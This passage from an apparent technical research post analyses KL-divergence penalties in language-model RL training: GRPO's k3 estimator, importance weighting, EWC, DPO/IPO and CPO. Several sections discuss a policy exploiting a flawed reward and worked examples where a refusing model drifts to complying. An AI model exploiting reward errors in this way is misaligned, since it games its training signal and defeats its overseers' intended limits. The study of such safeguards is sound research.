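- **In the reward:** the trainer subtracts $\beta k$ from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, which gives the first term. PPO-based RLHF usually does this with k1.
- **In the loss:** the trainer adds $\beta k$ to the loss and differentiates it, which gives the second term, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed. GRPO does this with k3.

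In both cases, the penalty's gradient is an average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ times some coefficient. A positive coefficient lowers the probability of the sampled response and a negative one raises it, so the coefficient acts as a restoring force. To find the correct coefficient, apply the product rule to k1. Its second term is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1:

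$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

The first term is therefore the entire gradient of the KL divergence, and the correct coefficient is $\log u$. The table gives the coefficient for each estimator and placement on fresh data.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\log u$ (correct) | $1$ (averages to zero) |
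| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ | $\log u$ (correct) |
| k3 | $\log u + 1/u - 1$ | $1 - 1/u$ |

k1 in the loss is no restraint at all. Its coefficient is always 1, whatever the reference policy, so it pushes down every response that the policy samples. If a policy answers "yes" 80% of the time, each sampled "yes" lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.2 and each sampled "no" raises them by 0.8. These pushes cancel on average and leave only noise.

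k2 has a biased value, yet it is the only one of the three with the correct gradient in the loss. Differentiating the square brings down a factor of $\log u$, which makes it equivalent to k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues presented this equivalence as new, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had derived the same gradient for k2 a few months earlier.

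k2 and k3 don't work in the reward, because they are positive for any departure from the reference, in either direction. At $u = 0.01$, k3 is 94.4, so the penalty pushes a response that is already too rare down even further. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, saw training collapse with k3 in this position. They also note that adding k3 to both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient. The table confirms this, as the two k3 coefficients sum to $\log u$.

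k3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but the restraint comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos make this point by multiplying the added term by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\log u + \lambda\left(\tfrac1u - 1\right).$$

The average of this formula is the KL divergence for every $\lambda$, but when the formula is used as a loss, its pull toward the reference is proportional to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no pull, and at $\lambda = -1$ the loss would push the policy away from the reference, even though the formula would still be an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

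### How strongly k3 pulls back

Write $v = 1/u$ for the reference-to-policy ratio. The Taylor expansion of the correct coefficient around $v = 1$ is

$$\log u = -\log v = (1-v) + \tfrac12(1-v)^2 + \tfrac13(1-v)^3 + \cdots$$

k3 in the loss keeps only the first term, which is why Liu and colleagues call it a first-order approximation. Its coefficient is never above the correct one, so it is too weak when the policy gives a response too often and too strong when it gives a response too rarely.

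| Policy-to-reference ratio $u$ | Correct coefficient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

When a response's probability is within 10% of its reference value, k3's coefficient differs from the correct one by only about 5%. When the response is 100 times as likely as under the reference, k3's coefficient is about a fifth of the correct one and can barely grow further, because it never exceeds 1. If a response has an advantage of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the correct penalty cancels that advantage once the response is about 148 times as likely as under the reference. k3 can offset at most 0.1 of the 0.5, however likely the response becomes.

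Tang and Munos identify what k3 in the loss minimizes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(1-\tfrac1u\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction (forward KL), averaged over the reference policy's responses. The two directions nearly agree close to the reference, but further away the choice changes where training ends up. The best policy under k3 in the loss is

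$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The correct penalty instead multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose that one response earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The end points are then:

| Probability in the reference policy | End point with the correct penalty | End point with k3 in the loss |
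|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.901 |
| 0.0001 | 0.688 | 0.900 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.900 |

A one-in-a-million response ends at about 2% with the correct penalty and 90% with k3, nearly as high as if it had been common from the start. This matters when the penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a flawed reward, because the exploit may well be a response the reference policy would almost never produce. In the top row, k3 is the more conservative penalty. It leaves about 10% of the probability on other responses, compared with 0.4% for the correct penalty, because k3's coefficient becomes very large when a response falls far below its reference probability.

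That strong pull also causes instability. Suppose a response's probability falls from 1% under the reference to 0.01% under the policy. A batch of 512 will then contain the response only about once in 20 batches, and when it appears, k3 gives it a coefficient of −99 where −4.61 would be correct. On average, k3 pulls the response back about 21 times as hard as the correct penalty would, but it does so in rare, very large updates. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of k3's coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence between the reference and the policy, which a few very large probability ratios can dominate.

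A penalty from MiniMax-01, another language model, uses the difference $\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as its coefficient. This avoids sudden large updates because the coefficient always lies between −1 and 1, but it restrains behaviour that has become more common during training even less than k3 does. For a response whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the coefficient is 0.0099, a hundredth of k3's.

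Tang and Munos regard using k3 in the loss as a bug. Someone training a model could choose forward KL on purpose, to keep the policy from losing behaviors the reference has. But anyone who chose k3 because it measures KL accurately is probably not getting the penalty they intended, and the difference grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

### The missing weight on older data

So far the samples have come from the current policy. When the trainer reuses a batch or works with stale data, they come from the rollout policy, and the average must be weighted by the importance ratio $\rho$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO applies this weight to the advantage but not to the KL term. A token whose probability under the policy has halved since sampling therefore counts twice as much in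 the penalty as it should.

The error from leaving out the weight depends on the policy's distance from the rollout policy, whereas k3's approximation error depends on its distance from the reference. As long as ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, leaving out the weight misstates a token's penalty by at most a quarter. That error resets with each new batch, while k3's can keep growing for the whole run.

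Omitting the importance weight makes k1 harmful as a loss. On data from the rollout policy, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is no longer zero, so minimizing the loss lowers the probability of whatever the rollout policy generated. This pushes the policy away from the rollout policy, and the gradient still doesn't depend on the reference policy.

Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO's term by multiplying k3 by $\rho$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a model that went through thousands of reinforcement learning steps, uses the same correction. It does more than account for old data, because the trainer differentiates the weight as well:

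$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\,k_3) = \rho\Big[\underbrace{\log u + \tfrac1u - 1}_{\text{from }\rho} + \underbrace{1 - \tfrac1u}_{\text{from }k_3}\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = \rho\,\log u\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The $1/u$ terms cancel and leave the correct coefficient times the correct weight. This works even on fresh data, where $\rho$ equals 1 but still has a gradient. The weight restores the first term of the product rule, which differentiating k3 alone leaves out.

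If the trainer treats $\rho$ as a constant, it corrects only the sampling error. In an extreme case, a token might have probability 0.1 under the reference policy, 0.05 under the rollout policy and 0.001 under the current policy. GRPO's original term gives this token a coefficient of −99. Multiplying by a constant $\rho$ of 0.02 reduces that to −1.98, while differentiating through $\rho$ as well gives −0.092. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, when a token is far less likely under the current policy than under the reference, the original k3 gives unbounded weights, and the resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade later samples.

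The correction was one of four stability changes in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, so we can't tell from the successful run how much it contributed. It also adds a risk, because the formula doesn't limit $\rho$. If the generating and training programs assign very different probabilities to a token, the resulting huge ratio now multiplies the KL term too. Two of the other changes reduce such differences. The trainer reuses the generating program's choice of subnetworks, and it restricts the policy to the tokens the sampler was allowed to choose from.

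Liu and colleagues propose limiting the ratio by clipping. Their simpler version subtracts $\beta$ times the penalty's coefficient from the advantage, then applies PPO's clipped objective to the result. Their other version clips the reward and the penalty separately, but the published formula clips the penalty on the wrong side. It applies PPO's minimum to the penalty before subtracting it. As a result, when a token is already more probable than under the reference, the penalty stops contributing a gradient once the ratio passes the upper limit, even though the token's probability is moving further from the reference. Using the maximum in the penalty would fix this.

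*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient in an estimator called k3+. Trainers can then log an unbiased KL estimate and still get the correct gradient on fresh data. On stale data, k3+ needs an importance weight because k2's gradient is biased there.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, regularized policy gradient (RPG), keeps distances small with reference resets, which happen every so many steps or when the average KL divergence per token passes a target. The reference policy also generates the data, so $u$ and $\rho$ are the same number and the gradient for a response with reward $R$ is

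$$\rho\,(R - \beta\log\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The trainer can store the old probabilities, so it doesn't need a second model in memory. Regular resets should also keep the policy close enough to the reference that the choice of estimator matters less, but the penalty then no longer limits total drift.

### Tokens or whole responses

Papers disagree about which of these gradients are correct, partly because some target the KL divergence at each token and others the divergence between whole responses. Let $u_t$ be the policy-to-reference ratio at token $t$. The gradient for whole responses is

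$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log u_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Each token's coefficient in the whole-response gradient includes all the divergence that follows it, because an early token affects which contexts come later. A token-level loss keeps only $\log u_t$. Suppose two opening words are each as likely under the policy as under the reference model, but after one of them the policy has drifted, with the log-ratio averaging 0.05 over the next 100 tokens. The whole-response gradient gives that word a coefficient of 5 and lowers its probability. A token-level loss gives it a coefficient of zero and corrects only the 100 tokens that follow.

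Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, so k2 in the loss gives the exact gradient. Most trainers instead apply k2 token by token, which gives what Tang and Munos call a partial gradient. Shah and colleagues target the whole-response divergence, so they count k1 in the reward as the only unbiased placement of k1 or k3. They don't cover k2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls its estimator unbiased, which is true for the divergence at each token in a given context, but the claim doesn't cover the effect on later contexts. Token-level k3 without the weight is harder to classify because it applies forward KL at each token, but in contexts that the policy itself reached. Tang and Munos show that it doesn't give even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

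Applying k3 to whole responses isn't a practical solution, because token ratios multiply along a response. If each of 1,000 tokens has a log-ratio of −0.01, the response's log-ratio is −10. The correct coefficient is then −10, but k3 gives about −22,000. For this reason, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) replaces k3 with k2 when working with whole-response probabilities. Applied to each token separately, k3 would give −0.01005, close to the correct −0.01.

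The accuracy of GRPO's penalty therefore depends on both the total drift and how it is spread over tokens. A response with a total log-ratio of 10 might have 500 tokens at 0.02 each, where k3's coefficient of 0.0198 is close to the correct 0.02. If it instead has two tokens at 5 each, k3's coefficient for each is 0.99 when it should be 5. These cases can't be told apart from a logged average, so anyone training with k3 should also check the largest token-level ratios.

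Old data makes the whole-response gradient hard to estimate because a response's importance weight is the product of its token ratios. If 4,096 tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 60. Shah and colleagues note that trainers avoid the resulting variance by using token-level weights or none at all, and that every configuration they studied then gives a biased gradient estimate for the whole-response divergence.

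## Quadratic, linear and old-data penalties

An exact KL penalty needs fresh samples from the policy and the reference policy's probabilities for them. Some regularizers save computation by omitting one or both. Elastic weight consolidation uses a quadratic with coefficients computed at a single point, and direct preference optimization computes its regularizer on a fixed dataset. Constrained policy optimization replaces a limit on behaviour with a linear approximation that it recomputes at every update. All three are accurate near the point where the trainer built them. Further away, a fixed quadratic or dataset can miss a large change almost entirely. Recomputing the linear approximation catches most such errors, but one update late.

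### A quadratic fixed at the start

The quadratic formula for KL divergence can itself serve as the penalty:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The trainer measures the Fisher matrix $F$ once, at the starting parameters $\theta_0$. After that, the penalty depends only on how far the parameters have moved, so computing it doesn't require running a second model or sampling.

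Suppose a model complies with a certain kind of request with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses, and that its only parameter is the log-odds of complying (the logit). If training raises the logit by 10, the probability of complying becomes 0.957. At the start, $F = 0.001 \times 0.999$, so the formula gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.000999 \times 10^2 = 0.05$ nats. The exact KL divergence is

$$0.957\,\ln\frac{0.957}{0.001} + 0.043\,\ln\frac{0.043}{0.999} \approx 6.4 \text{ nats},$$

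almost 130 times as much. From an even start the error runs the other way. Raising the logit by 5 takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.993, for which the formula gives 3.1 nats and the exact value is 0.65.

The slopes of the two penalties explain both errors. Let $\delta$ be the rise in the logit, $p_0$ the starting probability and $p$ the current one. The exact penalty pulls back with strength $\beta\,\delta\,p(1-p)$. The quadratic penalty pulls back with strength $\beta\,\delta\,p_0(1-p_0)$, because it keeps $p(1-p)$ at its starting value. Once the model complies half the time, the exact penalty pulls back 250 times as hard as the quadratic one. If the model instead starts at $p_0 = 1/2$, $p(1-p)$ can only shrink, so the quadratic penalty pulls too hard.

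These errors change where training ends up. Suppose complying earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0. The best policies under the two penalties are then:

| Starting probability | $\beta$ | End point, exact penalty | End point, quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.989 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.699 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.930 |

In the top row, compliance stays below 0.3% under the exact penalty but rises to almost 99% under the quadratic one. Raising $\beta$ above about 2.7 gives the quadratic penalty a stopping point near the start, but the better-scoring optimum near 97% remains. If $\beta$ is just above 2.7, one noisy update could push the policy past the stopping point.

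Unlike the KL divergence, the quadratic also depends on the choice of parameter. If the parameter were the probability instead of the logit, the quadratic would give 457 nats for the same change from 0.001 to 0.957. A network's weights are neither logits nor probabilities, so it's hard to know in advance whether the quadratic will overestimate or underestimate the KL divergence.

### Elastic weight consolidation

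The best-known Fisher penalty comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and tends to lose the earlier ones. The name for this is catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC). If training on task A ends at parameters $\theta_A^*$, training on task B then minimizes

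$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^*)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is task B's loss, $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for parameter $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts.

In the Bayesian justification for EWC, the data from task A determine a probability distribution over parameters, which becomes the starting belief for task B. Nobody can compute that distribution for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a normal distribution centred on $\theta_A^*$, whose logarithm is quadratic. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, calls the result a proxy for task A's loss that is "locally correct". *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) also analyses several related penalties as approximations of an old loss.

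EWC reduces forgetting in practice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit classification tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that held every weight equally preserved the first task better but left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC let the network retain the first and learn the second. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. In the original paper's Atari experiments, an agent learned ten games in turn, with human-level play in a game counting as 1 point. Agents without EWC never totalled more than 1. Agents with it learned several games but did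 not match ten separately trained networks.

To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game and added noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the Fisher values do partly reflect importance. But noise confined to directions where the formula predicts no effect did as much harm as the low-Fisher noise. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much some parameters matter. We would expect this error from the two-way example, where the logit of a rare response hardly matters at the start but matters a lot later.

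Dropping the off-diagonal entries of the matrix can make the understatement worse. Suppose 1,000 parameters feed equally into one logit. If they all move by the same small amount in the same direction, the full quadratic is 1,000 times the diagonal one. If half move up and half move down by that amount, the logit doesn't change and the full quadratic is zero, but the diagonal one is still positive. Raising $\lambda$ to correct the first case also increases the unnecessary penalty in the second.

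*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) identifies a further problem with the usual way of estimating $F$. EWC commonly uses the empirical Fisher, which averages the squared gradient of the loss on each old sample. Samples that the model already fits well have tiny gradients and barely contribute, so the penalty gives the least protection to the behaviour that was most reliable before training, even though later training can still erase it. If the behaviour to preserve in the same model is refusal, at probability 0.999, the gradient of the loss on a refusal is 0.001, and its square is one millionth. When the logit again moves by 10 toward compliance, the loss on that sample rises by 3.1 nats, but the penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) rises by only 0.00005.

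### Adding up quadratics

A third task raises the question of where to anchor the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested either one penalty for each earlier task or a single combined penalty, since the sum of two quadratics is a quadratic, but Huszár showed that this sum has the wrong centre.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and tasks A and B have losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Training on A ends at 0. Training on B with the penalty $\tfrac12\theta^2$ then ends at 0.5, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. Up to a constant, that sum is a quadratic centred at 0.5 with curvature 2. Separate penalties centred at 0 and 0.5, each with curvature 1, also have a combined curvature of 2, but their combined centre is 0.25 because task A counts twice, once through its own penalty and once through its effect on where training on B ended.

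Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, anchored at the latest parameters, and adds together the Fisher values of all earlier tasks. The storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Huszár also points out that tuning $\lambda$ carefully for each task could hide the double counting in experiments.

Moving the anchor resembles a reference reset, except that the accumulated stiffness stays. The Fisher values still come from the points where each task ended. The curvature is constant in this toy example because the losses are exactly quadratic, but it changes in a network. If the trainer still has an old dataset, Huszár's version with separate, corrected centres lets it drop that task's penalty and measure a new one. Without the data, the trainer can only use the old curvature.

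### Preference losses on a fixed dataset

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps its data but never refreshes it. Each entry in the dataset has a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward makes the difference in reward between the two responses equal to $\beta m$, where

$$m = \log u_w - \log u_l$$

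and $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the policy-to-reference ratios of the preferred and the rejected response.

The trainer can therefore fit the policy to the preferences directly, without a reward model and without generating anything.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes DPO and relatives such as identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as one family of losses, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f(\beta m)]$, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The members differ only in the convex function $f$.

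| Loss | $f(z)$ | Slope at $z=0$ | Curvature at $z=0$ | Slope at $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.047 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at the reference policy, where every $m$ is zero. Expanding $f$ around that point gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f(\beta m)] \approx f(0) + \underbrace{f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[m]}_{\text{preference}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[m^2]}_{\text{restraint}}.$$

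Since $f'(0)$ is negative, minimizing the preference term makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The restraint is smallest when the gap $m$ is zero for every pair. Where the expansion holds, a smooth loss behaves like IPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, so DPO acts like IPO with half the $\beta$. SLiC has no curvature at zero, so the expansion gives it no restraint there, and its restraint comes from the corner at $z = 1$ instead.

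The squared term looks like a KL penalty, and on the right samples it would be one. The loss k2, half the squared log-ratio, already gives the exact KL gradient when the policy supplies the samples. For pairs, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the policy-to-reference ratios of two responses that the policy samples independently. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\tfrac12 m^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(\log u_1-\log u_2)\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2))\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

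The cross terms vanish because the two responses are independent and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages zero over the policy's own samples. The two remaining terms are equal, which gives the factor of 2. (The published formula lacks this factor, but the direction is the same.)

DPO and IPO instead average the squared term over the dataset. IPO's loss is exactly quadratic, so the Taylor expansion has no error at any distance, but the choice of data still matters. The gradient of IPO's penalty would follow the KL gradient for the whole run if the pairs came from the current policy, but with a fixed dataset it does so only while the dataset resembles the policy's outputs. In Tang and colleagues' summarization runs, the squared term and the KL divergence rose together near the reference but no longer moved together further from it.

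### What the dataset leaves unmeasured

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, give a simple reason why the restraint and the KL divergence can differ. If the probabilities of both responses in a pair change by the same factor, $m$ stays the same. Suppose the reference policy gives 0.4 to each of two responses in the dataset and 0.2 to a third response outside it. A policy that gives 0.04 to each of the first two and 0.92 to the third has $m = 0$. The restraint is therefore zero, as it was at the start, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.22 nats.

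In Tang and colleagues' counterexample, the squared loss can also keep the policy away from the reference. The reference is a mixture of three normal distributions with standard deviation 0.1, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The policy is the same mixture shifted by $c$, its only parameter. The data come from three narrower normal distributions at random positions. Both the KL divergence and the squared loss are zero at $c = 0$, but the squared loss has other minima, some far from zero. Gradient descent on the squared loss can stop at one of these and never reduce the KL divergence to zero.

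A simplified dataset with only the points 0 and 0.8 shows how such a minimum arises. At $c = 0.8$, the policy's peaks are at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the first two line up with the reference's peaks at the data points. Half the squared log-ratio averages 0.04 over the two points, compared with about 27 at $c = 0.4$, and the restraint resists moving $c$ in either direction. But 30% of the policy's samples come from the peak at 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability, so the KL divergence is about 9.6 nats.

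DPO's pairwise version would do even worse at $c = 0.4$. Both points are more than 1,000 times less likely there than under the reference, but the two factors are similar, so $m$ has a magnitude of only about 0.3.

Training starts at the reference, where the two measures agree, and Tang and colleagues see this as a reason for some optimism. I think that's fair for a short run. In a longer run, the preference term has more time to move the policy out of the region where the measures agree, and a fixed dataset isn't updated with samples from the changed policy.

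Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the regularizer with the average log-probability of the data that trained the reference policy, such as its fine-tuning examples. This keeps the policy from assigning those examples low probability, and it removes the need for a reference model. But it approximates forward KL, so, like k3 in the loss, it does little to limit responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

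Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use the older description of DPO in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*. They write that its loss implicitly penalizes KL divergence from the reference, though they also criticize it for relying on a fixed dataset. Their own method adds a penalty on differences between the internal representations of the trained model and the reference, but it computes these differences on the same dataset.

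### Losses that fade and losses that push back

Even on the dataset itself, the losses differ in how they treat a pair whose gap $m$ is already large. DPO always pushes the gap wider, though more weakly as it grows. SLiC stops pushing once the gap reaches $1/\beta$, and IPO pushes any larger gap back toward that value.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and a dataset in which the first always beats the second and third, and the second always beats the third. The reference gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. Under DPO, the policy moves toward giving the first response every time, despite the penalty meant to restrain it. Under IPO, training stops at probabilities of about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, the best compromise between the three pairs.

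How often this matters depends on how consistent the preferences are. If people prefer one response 80% of the time and the dataset reflects that, DPO's loss is lowest at $\beta m = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$, a finite gap. Tang and colleagues expect fading losses to behave reasonably because real preferences are almost never unanimous, while Jiang and colleagues regard deterministic preferences as the usual case. Both can be right, because people may disagree about a pair that appears in the dataset only once, with one label. The loss for that pair then doesn't limit its gap, so any limit has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels or from stopping training early.

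### Linearized constraints

Another approach is to limit a particular behaviour directly. The trainer defines a cost, such as 1 for each prohibited action, and requires the expected total cost $J_C$ to stay below a limit $d$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced a method of the same name (CPO) for doing this with neural networks. At each update, CPO chooses a parameter change $\delta$ by solving

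$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top\delta \le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \le s.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost, $c = J_C - d$ is the current excess of the cost over its limit $d$, $H$ is the Fisher matrix at the current policy, and $s$ is the KL limit for one update. The problem uses linear approximations of the reward and the cost, and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence.

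CPO's linear cost combines two approximations. CPO first replaces the true cost with a surrogate that uses the old policy's contexts, then linearizes the surrogate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that the surrogate matches the true cost in value and gradient at the current policy, so it is a first-order approximation even when it isn't linear.

The linear approximation can be far off for the model that complies with probability 0.001. Suppose the limit on compliance is 0.02, the reward favours complying, and the KL limit $s$ is 0.01. The quadratic approximation to the KL then allows the logit to rise by 4.47. The linear approximation predicts a compliance probability of 0.0055 after that step, well within the compliance limit, but the actual probability is 0.081. The actual KL divergence is 0.28 nats, 28 times the KL limit.

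CPO guards against this with a line search. Before accepting a step, it computes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. The search would reject the step in the example, but it doesn't correct the error in the surrogate itself that comes from changed contexts.

Repeating the linearization at each update corrects much of the error that gets through. If the trainer had accepted the bad step, it would measure compliance at 0.081 at the next update, find that the limit was broken, and take a recovery step that only lowers the cost. The following updates would take compliance to 0.050, 0.027, 0.021 and 0.020, because each one starts from a new measurement and a new slope. A linearization computed only once, at the start of the run, would never reflect the error. For a logit rise of 10, it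 would still predict a compliance rate of 0.011, when the actual rate is 0.957.

Each update can still break the limit, though, and the guarantee is loose. For a discount factor $\gamma$, *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2s}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $s = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted excess is 140. If each action costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound permits anything. Reducing the excess to 1 would take a KL limit of about 0.0000005. The bound also assumes that the update solves the surrogate problem exactly, which the practical algorithm doesn't.

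The experiments give conflicting evidence about how much this matters. In the original simulated robot tasks, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while fixed penalties were hard to tune. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to very large costs, and with a coefficient of 5 the robot earned no reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later tested CPO on 18 harder tasks and found that it broke the limit on nearly all of them. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO, with the excess cost measured at the end of training.

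| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.33 | 0.018 |

The adaptive methods raise the penalty coefficient while the measured cost is above the limit, so a persistent error eventually leads to a stronger penalty. CPO recalculates its coefficient from scratch at each update, without accumulating past violations. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors. Their comparison may be somewhat harsh on CPO because it left out a learned failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in most of the original tasks. The adaptive methods' lower costs also came with much less reward.

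*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) avoids some of the approximation by first finding the best constrained policy without using the network's parameters, then fitting the network to it. The method outperformed earlier ones on several robot locomotion tasks, but it still relies on data from the current policy, and its limit on constraint violations is approximate.

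That dependence on current data is especially a problem when the behaviour is rare. At a compliance rate of 0.001, a batch of 512 responses to the relevant requests contains no compliant response about 60% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, and so is its estimated gradient if the trainer computes it from the costs alone. The constraint then has no effect on that update, however often the trainer has recomputed the linear approximation.

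## What an exact KL penalty leaves open

If a trainer could compute KL divergence exactly at any distance from the reference policy, the errors of k3, fixed quadratics and old datasets would disappear, but the guarantee far from the reference would still be weak. The exact penalty on a rare response grows only as the logarithm of its rarity, so a large enough reward can make almost any response common, including one rewarded because of a scoring error. Reference resets restore the accuracy of local approximations, but they also remove the limit on how far the policy can go.

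### The best policy under the penalty

The formula for the best policy under the penalty has a short proof. For a single prompt $x$, write it with its normalizing constant $Z$:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_\star/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the penalized objective into

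$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\star).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when $\pi_\theta = \pi_\star$, so $\pi_\star$ is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for a reward with an upper limit. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the more general condition that $Z$ must be finite.

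Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ plays the part of the evidence. The relative odds of two responses are then

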